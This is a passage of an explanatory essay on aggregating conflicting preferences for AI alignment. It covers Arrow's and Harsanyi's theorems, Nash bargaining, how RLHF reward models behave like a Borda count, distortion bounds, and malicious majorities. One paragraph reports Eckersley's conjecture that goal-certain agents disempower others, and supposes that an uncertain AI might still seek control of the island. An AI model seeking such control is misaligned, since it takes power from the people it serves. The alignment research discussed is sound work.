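The island's rankings illustrate the main step of a standard proof. Suppose a rule always follows the 40 and the 35 when they agree. They both prefer Y to Z, so the rule ranks Y above Z. If it also ranks X above Z, the 40 get their way against everybody else, because only they prefer X to Z. If it doesn't, Z is at least level with X, and since Y is above Z, Y must be above X. Only the 35 prefer Y to X, so they get their way against everybody else. Using independence, one can then show that a group that prevails alone on one pair of options prevails on every pair. So any group of two or more people that always gets its way contains a smaller group that does too. Unanimity means that all 100 people together always get their way,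 and repeating the argument shrinks the group to one person, who is a dictator.

Each rule avoids the theorem by giving something up.

| Rule | Result on the island | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A cycle | Ordering |
| Plurality | X | Independence, and sometimes unanimity |
| Borda count | Y | Independence |
| Maximal lottery | X 50%, Y 20%, Z 30% | Ordering, because it gives probabilities instead of a ranking |
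| Ranking options only where everyone agrees | No ranking of X, Y and Z | Ordering |
| One person's ranking | That person's favourite | Non-dictatorship |
| Sum of utilities | Z | The restriction to rankings, because it compares people's gains and losses |
| Worst-off rule | X 7/15, Y 2/15, Z 6/15 | The restriction to rankings, because it compares how well off people are |

Plurality violates independence. If the 35 decide that they like Z slightly more than Y, Z now beats X by 60 votes to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Z. The Borda count also violates it. If six of the 40 move Z above Y, Y drops to 104 points and X wins with 105, although everybody still ranks X and Y in the same order.

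Independence is probably the easiest condition to question. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore shouldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. How people rank the other available options is at least weak evidence of how much they care about the choice between two of them, which comparing only those two leaves out. Amartya Sen showed that even unanimity, which looks much safer, can conflict with minimal personal rights.

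### Strategic voting

The six people in the Borda example may have changed their rankings without changing their minds. They want X to win, so they have a reason to claim that they prefer Z to Y even if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 15-person Borda election in which a single voter can change the result by misreporting their preferences. The voter moves the likely winner from third place to last and their own second choice to first, which turns a 52 to 51 defeat for that second choice into a 52 to 51 victory.

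The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that Borda isn't the only rule under which voters can gain by lying about their preferences. If a rule always picks exactly one winner from people's rankings, works for all possible rankings, and allows at least three options to win in some circumstances, then somebody can sometimes get a better result by lying, unless the rule is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common. A voter may also need to know a lot about other people's votes, and for some rules the best lie is computationally hard to find. These obstacles offer less protection once voters have capable AI systems to help them.

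An AI that learns what people want from their behaviour instead of asking them can still be misled, because people who know it is watching can misrepresent their preferences through their actions as well as their words.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Arrow allowed his rules to use only rankings because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that dropping this restriction is the most promising way out of his impossibility theorem. Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one thing to another on their own scale, unless those scales are comparable between people.

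The sum of utilities shows how much depends on this. If we multiply all the utilities of the 40 by 1.3, the total for X rises to 57 and X beats Z. The multiplication wouldn't change any choice that the 40 would ever make, even between lotteries, so their behaviour can't tell us whether to do it. (The original table also contains a decision of this kind, because it gives every person's best plan a 1 and worst plan a 0.)

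Different rules require different comparisons between people. To add utilities, an AI must compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss, but not how well off they are overall. The worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off. Both comparisons are hard if utility means private experience. If it means how far people get what they want, we could treat everyone's best outcomes as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, but then someone satisfied only by caviar counts as badly off on a diet that would satisfy a person with modest tastes. Comparing resources or abilities is easier, though it may miss some of what people care about.

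Some comparisons are still easy. Hardly anybody doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a pinprick is for another. Rough comparisons can also be enough. On the island, if the other two groups' figures are right, Z has the largest total as long as the correct multiplier for the 40 is below about 1.29. An AI confident that the multiplier is between 0.8 and 1.2 wouldn't need to know its exact value.

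Grades are another way to get more information. If everybody labels each plan "good", "poor" or "terrible", the group can rank the plans by their median grades. This method satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd. Suppose the islanders call anything worth 0.9 or more "good", anything worth 0.2 "poor", and anything worth 0 "terrible". The median grade is then "good" for Z and "poor" for X and Y. But the method only works if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their standards can differ without limit, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

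### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk, without first assuming that adding utilities is right. In its usual form, the theorem assumes that each person values a lottery at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and that the group's preferences work the same way. It also assumes unanimity, meaning that the group is indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and prefers one if everyone does.

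Since the group must be indifferent whenever every individual is, its score for a prospect can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Now mix two prospects by tossing a fair coin. Each person's utility for the mixture is halfway between their utilities for the two prospects, and so is the group's score. Only a linear formula treats every such mixture correctly. Leaving aside a constant that makes no difference to the ranking, the formula is

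group score = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight on it.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. On the island, Z wins with equal weights. X wins if each of the 40 gets a weight of 1.3, and Y wins by 183 to 182.5 if each of the 35 gets a weight of 5. All three sets of weights satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis or rest on value judgments, depending on how much factual information was available about the individuals. An AI that understood people very well might therefore narrow down the weights. It would still need some reason to give equal weight to equal interests, since somebody who cares only about their own tribe could know the same facts.

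Harsanyi's assumptions are also open to question. Suppose two patients equally need the only available kidney. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. With equal weights, the coin toss scores no higher under Harsanyi's formula, because the value of a lottery is only the average of the values of its results. For the same reason, neither of the island's lotteries can score higher than Z. Anyone who still prefers a lottery because it is fairer has to reject the assumption that a group should evaluate risks as a single rational person does.

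A unanimous preference can also rest on a mistake. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. Two countries may both want a war for the same reason, and an AI that respected their unanimous wish would be acting on at least one mistaken belief.

### Bargaining

Bargaining theory avoids comparing utilities between people, but it requires specifying what happens if they fail to agree. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that fallback. If U₁ is the first person's utility from a deal and d₁ is their utility without one, the quantity to maximise is (U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ). The scale used for each person's utilities doesn't affect which deal is best, because multiplying one person's utilities by 1.3, for example, makes every possible product 1.3 times as large.

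Suppose that if the islanders failed to agree, everyone would have a utility of 0, perhaps because the groups would fight and wreck all three plans. If lotteries are allowed and each of the 100 people counts as one bargainer, Nash's solution gives X a probability of about 43 percent and Z about 57 percent, and never chooses Y. The expected utilities are about 0.43 for the group of 40, 0.51 for the group of 35 and 0.65 for the group of 25.

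Suppose that the 40 are better armed, and could each secure 0.3 in a fight while everyone else got 0. The probability of X then rises to about 61 percent, even though nobody's wishes have changed, because the 40 have less to lose from refusing a deal. If the fallback is that one of the three plans goes ahead, there is no bargain, because each plan is some group's favourite, and that group would lose from any change and can refuse.

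Because Nash's solution depends on power in this way, it is a plausible prediction of what well-informed negotiators would accept, but a much less attractive guide to what an AI ought to do for everyone. A group could improve its position by making disagreement worse for the others. Humanity as a whole also has no obvious fallback. If people fail to agree on an alignment target, perhaps nobody builds the AI, the first developer to succeed imposes its own target, or countries fight over it. The bargain would differ depending on which of these outcomes is taken as the fallback. A designer could write in a fair fallback instead of a realistic one, but that would require the kind of moral judgment that bargaining seemed to avoid.

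### Conflict within one person's values

The table gives each islander a neat set of numbers, but many people's values may not be so orderly. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. He relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which apply even to a single decision-maker with no voters to satisfy. He doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, which he thinks may not apply to AI because it depends on two constraints, the incomparability of people's preferences and the need to give them a reason to be honest. (The honesty constraint belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and isn't one of Arrow's conditions.)

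One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows. Suppose there is a population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. Next, removing the inequality, so that everyone has a life only slightly better than those of the added people, seems at least as good if enough people were added. Then making everybody a little happier still, though their lives remain barely worth living, is surely better. Together, these steps imply that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the original, very happy population. Yet most people also think that at least one very happy population is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. No complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four judgments.

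Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't avoid this problem, because the people who supervise an AI may make all four judgments when they compare cases. He proposes building the uncertainty into the objective and describes two ways to do it.

If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, an AI could refuse to rank some of these pairs. It would have to leave at least two of the three comparisons open, because any two would settle the third. For example, an AI that accepts that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z must also accept that X is better than Z.

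Alternatively, the AI could give each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n judgments, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. With three judgments, for example, every possible ranking of X, Y and Z violates at least one of the majority judgments, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least one third.

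Neither method specifies what to do when the comparison is unclear. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random among the well-supported options, though he admits that none is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones mostly won't. The claim about uncertain agents seems doubtful, because an AI that couldn't decide between X, Y and Z might still seek control of the island to help with all three.

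In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang objects to putting values on one scale. She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law above or below one in graphic design. If the careers were equally good, a small pay rise in law would make law the better choice, but often the person still couldn't rank them. A weighted score can't represent this because it always produces a winner or a tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, similarly argues that agents built to optimise several objectives are structurally unable to identify options that can't be measured on a common scale.

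Chang thinks that people settle such choices by committing to an option, which gives them a reason to prefer it that they didn't have before. In a talk summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she said that machines could predict such a commitment but could never make it for someone. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) describes forcing a ranking on such options as "a kind of value distortion", which becomes misalignment when a system acts on it at scale. She proposes that AI recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. Her research team is developing tools for this, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

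Eckersley's unranked pairs wouldn't satisfy Chang. She says that when options are incomparable, or when we don't know which is better, their merits give us no reason not to toss a coin, but that we may never settle a hard choice that way. This is the less convincing part of her view, because someone torn between two good careers could surely toss a coin without making a mistake. But her objection to a single scale doesn't depend on it. If the 35 can't say how good Z is compared with Y, and any figure from 0.3 to 0.9 would be reasonable, then the total for Z could be anywhere from 35.5 to 56.5. X has 45, so we can no longer pick a winner by adding up utilities. Commitment can help one person decide what they value, but it doesn't give the 40 a reason to live with the result.

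### What the impossibility results prove

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule for combining preferences based on rankings breaks at least one of five conditions. The political scientist William Riker took this to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists have moved beyond such readings and now study the trade-offs between rules. That seems right, because the theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad, or that an alignment target based on one of them is indefensible. People who propose such a target can explain which condition it breaks and why they accept that. But they can't defend it by saying that it simply follows from what people want, with no further value judgment.

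The theorem is also about what could go wrong under some possible set of preferences. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees of this kind typically address the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. If all 100 islanders ranked a fourth plan, such as burning down the island, below the other three, none of the five rules would choose it.

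The rules can also agree on a good compromise. Suppose the AI thinks of a new plan, V, that everyone ranks second and values at 0.95. V beats every other plan in a majority vote, wins the Borda count, has the highest total utility, and is best for the worst-off group. The maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, and so does Nash's solution if the fallback is 0 for everyone. Only plurality still picks X. The island's conflict was so hard to settle partly because there was no plan like V. A capable AI might do more good by looking for one than by applying the ideal rule to the original three plans. But such a plan may not exist, especially where what one group wants harms another.

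Without V, people who know what each rule will choose have a reason to support the one that favours them. The 40 would choose plurality, the 35 the Borda count, and the 25 the sum of utilities. Voting on the rule would reproduce the original cycle: plurality beats Borda by 65 to 35, Borda beats the sum of utilities by 75 to 25, and the sum of utilities beats plurality by 60 to 40. The islanders would be more likely to agree on a rule if it covered many future decisions and no one could yet tell which ones they would lose.

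## How current training settles disagreement

Chatbot developers already combine people's conflicting preferences whenever they use preference training. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many people's choices into a single score for each answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used by all the leading labs. RLHF's way of handling disagreement is therefore a widely used rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it for how well it combines them.

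### From paired answers to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. They usually assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

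P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted chance that a response is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when the response leads by one point, and 88 percent when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The developers then train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(t × r), where r is the answer's score and t is a number the developers choose. A larger t means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high scores.

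### Disagreement as noise

Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B. The reward model can match this by scoring A one point higher. It would give the same scores if all 100 slightly preferred A but each had a 27 percent chance of picking B by mistake. The Bradley–Terry model describes only the second situation, in which each answer has one true score that annotators perceive with some error. It therefore treats the 27 people who preferred B as if they had chosen it by mistake.

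*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as a model aligned with a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as label noise when annotators "make mistakes or disagree", though it also grants that some tasks may have no correct preference. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems often take a majority vote among the annotators on each pair and train only on the winner, which makes a 51 to 49 split look the same as a unanimous choice.

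Treating disagreement as error makes sense for some questions. If 73 of 100 programmers say that a piece of code works, the other 27 are probably wrong. But it makes much less sense when annotators disagree about whether a joke is cruel.

### A hidden Borda count

A reward model that gives each answer one score must resolve these conflicts somehow. One theorem covers the ideal case, in which comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. The scores then rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks each answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival answer.

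If the reward model predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit, and if it predicts too high a rate, lowering the score improves it. So at the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the answers with the highest scores are the ones that win most often.

The three island plans from the previous section show what this does to a majority cycle. X, Y and Z are now three answers to one prompt, compared equally often, and the 100 islanders are annotators who always pick the plan they prefer.

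| Pair | What the islanders choose | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X, 65% of the time | Y, 52% of the time |
| Y and Z | Y, 75% of the time | Y, 58% of the time |
| Z and X | Z, 60% of the time | X, 57% of the time |

The reward model gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairs, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. It still matches the average win rates (55 percent for Y, 52.5 percent for X and 42.5 percent for Z), so Y gets the highest score.

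The second stage of training can turn this narrow lead into near certainty. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, then with t = 1 the trained model would give Y 38 percent of the time, X 35 percent and Z 27 percent. With t = 50, it would give Y 97 percent of the time. (If the developers had first taken a majority vote on each pair, each plan would have won one contest and lost one, and all three would have ended up with the same score.)

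RLHF therefore shares the Borda count's bias towards broadly acceptable options. Suppose annotators compare ten answers to a political question. A majority of 51 percent rank a blunt answer first and a diplomatic one second, while the rest rank the diplomatic answer first and the blunt one last. The blunt answer would win a direct vote between the two, but it wins only 51 percent of its comparisons overall, while the diplomatic answer wins 94 percent. Favouring the diplomatic answer seems a good result for a chatbot that must give everybody the same answer.

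The same rule works against answers that a minority badly wants. Suppose a user asks how to cope with a death in the family, and 30 percent of annotators would find a religious answer a great comfort. The others think it slightly out of place and rank it last. The religious answer wins 30 percent of its comparisons, the same share it would win if those annotators found it only mildly comforting.

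### Near-duplicate answers

In RLHF, people choose among whatever answers the language model happened to write, whereas election officials know the candidates before the vote. The model may write the same answer several times in different words, and these copies can change the result.

Suppose a paraphrase of Y is added to the island's three plans, and annotators choose between Y and its paraphrase by tossing a coin. X does well against Y, so facing a second version of Y raises X's average win rate to 56.7 percent. Y's average falls to 53.3 percent. X therefore gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their opinion of any plan.

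Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If Y and its paraphrase count for half each, Y wins again, by 54 percent to 52.5. But somebody has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers. "You should tell her" and "you should not tell her" differ by one word, so a poor measure might treat them as copies.

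### Overruling a unanimous choice

The Borda count respects unanimity, but a trained reward model may not. The theorem assumes that the model can score every answer independently, and such a model would be useless for answers it had never seen. Real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that scoring answers this way can reverse a unanimous preference when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

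Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the problem in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that needs only one annotator. To use numbers that fit their example, suppose each answer has two features, detail and courtesy. The annotator values courtesy ten times as much as detail, so their own score for an answer is 0.1 × detail + courtesy.

| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Annotator's score |
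|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The annotator prefers A to C and C to B. The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, which limits their size. A wins two of the three comparisons and differs from B and C mostly in detail, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail. B and C are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit. The reward model therefore scores C below B, even though the only person it learned from prefers C.

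With several annotators, disagreement can limit the weights even without an explicit limit. If annotators are evenly split between preferring detailed answers and brief ones, a large weight on detail would give half the recorded choices a very low probability, so training keeps that weight small. Training can then fit these disagreements at the expense of a rare or subtle difference that annotators agree on.

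A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. In one of their constructions, two thirds of the annotators disagree with the other third about every pair of answers except one, and the reward model ranks that pair the wrong way round. These carefully arranged cases don't show how often a large reward model contradicts a real consensus, but they do mean that developers can't rely on the training method alone to prevent it.

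Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a fix that doesn't change the training method. They show that, under suitable assumptions, reward models that use a weighted sum satisfy unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which answers can differ and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart. Real data don't meet these conditions, though developers have some control over which pairs annotators see. Even if they did, the reward model could still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Ge and colleagues had restored both properties by replacing the training method with a different voting rule, which would be a bigger change for developers.

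The same mathematics applies if the "voters" are not people but written principles, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

### Why choices do not reveal welfare

A more basic problem remains even if the reward model matches every win rate exactly. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points, 45 percent prefer B to A by 3.33 points, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own scores. Someone in the first group picks A 88 percent of the time, and someone in the second picks it about 3.5 percent of the time. Overall, A wins 0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.035, or 50 percent, of the time.

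A population indifferent between A and B would also choose A 50 percent of the time. But in the divided population, 55 percent of people prefer A by 2 points and 45 percent prefer B by 3.33, so B is better on average by 0.45 × 3.33 − 0.55 × 2, or about 0.4 points. If the developers have only one choice from each person, they can't tell the two populations apart however much data they collect, because both produce a 50-50 split.

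The cause is the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Going from indifference to a 2-point preference raises the chance that a person chooses the preferred option by 38 percentage points. Going from 2 points to 3.33 adds only about 9 more, because the person was already choosing it fairly reliably. Strong feelings show up in the data, but less than they should. Halpern and colleagues note that welfare can be recovered from the win rates only if the curve is a straight line.

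This calculation also assumes that we can compare points between people, which the previous section showed is disputed. The Bradley–Terry model effectively uses consistency as the common unit. Someone who picks A every time counts as caring more than someone who wavers, though the first person may only have read the answers more carefully.

### How much welfare training can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion. It is the best average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people might get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

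They put every utility between 0 and 1 and multiply differences in utility by a number β in the Bradley–Terry formula. A higher β means choices follow utility more reliably. With β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3 percent of the time, and an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 62 percent of the time.

Their first result applies to every training method that gets one comparison from each person. However many people take part, no such method can guarantee a distortion below

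(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5, and close to β ÷ 2 for larger values. A population much like the one in their proof shows why. There are many possible answers, and one of them is special. Twenty percent of people value the special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A training method sees nothing but coin tosses and can only guess which answer is special. That answer has an average utility of 0.2, and the others have 0.08.

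Under this formula, the first tenth of a point of utility raises the chance of a choice by about 12 percentage points, but a full point raises it by only 49, or about 5 per tenth. Per unit of utility, the weakest preferences therefore affect the data roughly 2.5 times as much as the strongest ones do, and no method can avoid a distortion of this size.

RLHF does somewhat worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that without a drift penalty, when the model is free to give any answer, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most proportional to β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the lowest distortion that any method could guarantee with the same data.

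### When the comparisons come from somewhere else

The more alarming result of Gölz and colleagues is that when a model must stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers and works roughly as follows for β = 10.

| Group | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

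Nearly everybody likes C best, but the language model almost never produces it, and the drift penalty stops the model from learning to. In practice, that leaves A and B. A is clearly better, with an average utility of 0.1 compared with 0.001 for B.

Suppose, however, that C appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. A beats C about 6 times in 10,000. B beats it about 10 times in 10,000, because a tiny group loves B. B therefore gets a higher score than A. The trained model gives B nearly all the time, and people get about a hundredth of the utility they could have had.

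*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, gives a much more favourable verdict. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues don't dispute the exponential result, but they show that it comes from the mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the original model tends to give. They also study a version of RLHF that clips the scores, capping extreme values, before using them to train the language model.

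If annotators compare answers drawn from the original model, the distortion of this version grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method, though perhaps with a larger constant. If the answers come from a different source, the distortion is roughly proportional to β × B in a regime the paper calls representative. B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sources. For instance, if no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in one source as in the other, B is about 7. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open, so the two papers are compatible.

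The practical lesson is to collect comparisons of answers from the model being trained, rather than reuse old comparisons of another model's answers. "Decent" here means only that RLHF does about as well as the data allow, and with β = 5 even the best method can guarantee only 39 percent of the achievable average. An average can also be high while some group does very badly.

These are worst cases, and the one experiment with measured ratings suggests that typical losses are smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The experiment simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with the ratings of people held out of training. At β = 4, the best guarantee for the whole population is a distortion of about 2.1, but Nash learning (an alternative to RLHF) had a distortion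 of only 1.27 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups.

That is a loss of about a fifth, on a very low-stakes question. In the main test, where people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, the same method raised average welfare above that of a nearly random choice of coffee but lowered it for several groups. Its worst-group distortion was 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from picking a coffee at random.

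### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning trains a model to play a game against a rival model, without assigning scores to answers. Both models answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The aim is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Developers can approximate this by training the model against versions of itself.

With a single prompt and no drift penalty, the result is the maximal lottery from the previous section. The island's cycle survives as variety in the answers, where RLHF would have forced it into a ranking. An exact copy of Y would change nothing, because the two copies would just share Y's probability. (Near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are.)

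Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds for any original model, any drift penalty and any mixture of comparisons, including the mixture that made RLHF fail in the example with C. Nash learning has this guarantee because it wins at least half its games against every possible rival, including the model with the highest average utility. A model with much lower average utility could do this only through the extra influence of weak preferences, which is limited to a factor of about 2.5 when β = 5.

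This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when comparison data come from a mixture of models, but a weaker reason to think it treats minorities well. If one answer beats every other by 51 to 49, an unpenalised Nash learner gives that answer every time, so 49 percent of people can lose every time. It varies its answers only when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

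### Asking each person more than once

Developers could try to recover the lost information about how strongly each person feels by asking more questions. Suppose each annotator in the earlier population, where 20 percent love one special answer, compares that answer with two different rivals. The 20 percent will nearly always pick it both times. Across the whole population, about 31 percent of annotators will pick it twice, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary answer, which is the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. This difference distinguishes the special answer from an ordinary one, even though its overall win rate is still 50 percent.

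Halpern and colleagues report two studies in which a pair of comparisons from each annotator is enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. Developers could then maximise average welfare or choose a more egalitarian goal. Other researchers have proposed asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, because response times provide information about how strong a preference is.

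Asking each annotator more questions doesn't help if the training method doesn't use the record of who answered them. RLHF and Nash learning both pool all the comparisons and use only the overall win rates, so Gölz and colleagues' lower limit still applies whether each person makes two comparisons or twenty. To benefit from the extra questions, developers would have to keep each annotator's answers together and train on the patterns in them, which takes little work compared with collecting the data. But the results depend on each person's choices following the Bradley–Terry formula or something similar, and a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes would lead to a wrong estimate of how much they care.

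### Annotators who exaggerate

Any method that responds to strength of feeling gives people a reason to overstate it. Among the 80 percent who mildly dislike the special answer, an honest annotator rejects it 62 percent of the time. If they all rejected it every time, its win rate would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, and the reward model would rank it last. They would be exaggerating how strongly they dislike it without lying about which answer they prefer.

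Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One solution is to split the system's behaviour into separate choices between two options and hold a vote on each. Only the direction of a person's preference counts, so exaggeration has no effect, and voting against their own preference can only make the option they like less more likely. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to rules that choose among three or more options. The drawback is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. The 80 percent would defeat the special answer in every vote, and average utility would be 0.08 where 0.2 was possible.

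Another solution is to draw one person at random and train the system on that person's preferences. Nobody gains by misreporting, because the person drawn is best served by having told the truth and everyone else's reports are ignored. A minority also has a chance of getting its way in proportion to its size, which a vote wouldn't give it. But this "random dictatorship" can miss an excellent compromise. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one other answer at 0.99. The draw always picks somebody's favourite, for an average utility of 0.01 rather than 0.99. Alipour and Goyal find that the method's distortion grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which for a language model is practically unlimited.

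Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that estimates what annotators want and combines the estimates by taking a median. It doesn't protect perfectly against exaggeration, but annotators gain little by exaggerating because an extreme report barely moves a median.

All of these protections give people a reason to report honestly what they want. An annotator who sincerely wants answers that help harm another group would still count the same as anyone else.

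## People and groups who want to harm others

Malice is a separate problem for any rule that combines preferences, because counting the victim and the person who hates them equally doesn't protect the victim. Some rules that count each person once still give the hater more influence.

Thomas Cederborg examines several such rules in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). He assumes throughout that the AI knows exactly what everybody wants and follows the rule exactly, so any bad result comes from the rule.

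Malice may not be rare. A commenter under Cederborg's post cites survey results in which over 16 percent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell, and over 20 percent that they would take a punch to ensure someone they disliked received two. These figures are weak evidence of what people would ask a powerful AI to do, because agreeing with a survey question has no consequences and some respondents may have been thinking of murderers. But under some rules, far fewer than 16 percent would be enough to cause a disaster.

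### A majority that mildly prefers cruelty

Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything, and think it would be "sort of nice" if a powerful AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. If the AI always picks the option that beats every other option in a majority vote, it must hurt the 49 percent. A maximal lottery wouldn't protect them, because it also chooses that option with certainty.

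A majority vote can approve cruelty that the majority barely cares about, because it doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. If the cruelty is worth 0.01 to each of 51 people and takes a full point from each of the other 49, the total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 49.

Majority rule is less dangerous in ordinary politics because persecuting a minority is difficult and risky. People with only a weak wish to hurt a minority won't vote for a policy that could start a civil war, and constitutions and courts also restrain the majority. Cederborg points out that a powerful enough AI could carry out the persecution with no sacrifice or risk for the majority. People's trust in voting rules comes from settings where the losers could fight back, so it may not be justified for an AI this powerful.

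Adding up utilities would prevent this cruelty but allow others. If 1,000 people each gain 0.01 from watching one person suffer, their total gain of 10 outweighs the victim's loss of 1.

### One person who outvotes eight billion

Before an AI can add up people's utilities, it has to put them on a common scale. One proposal, variance normalisation, rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance (the average squared distance from that person's own mean). Cederborg argues that this could give one very unusual person complete control, even though it seems to give everybody an equal say.

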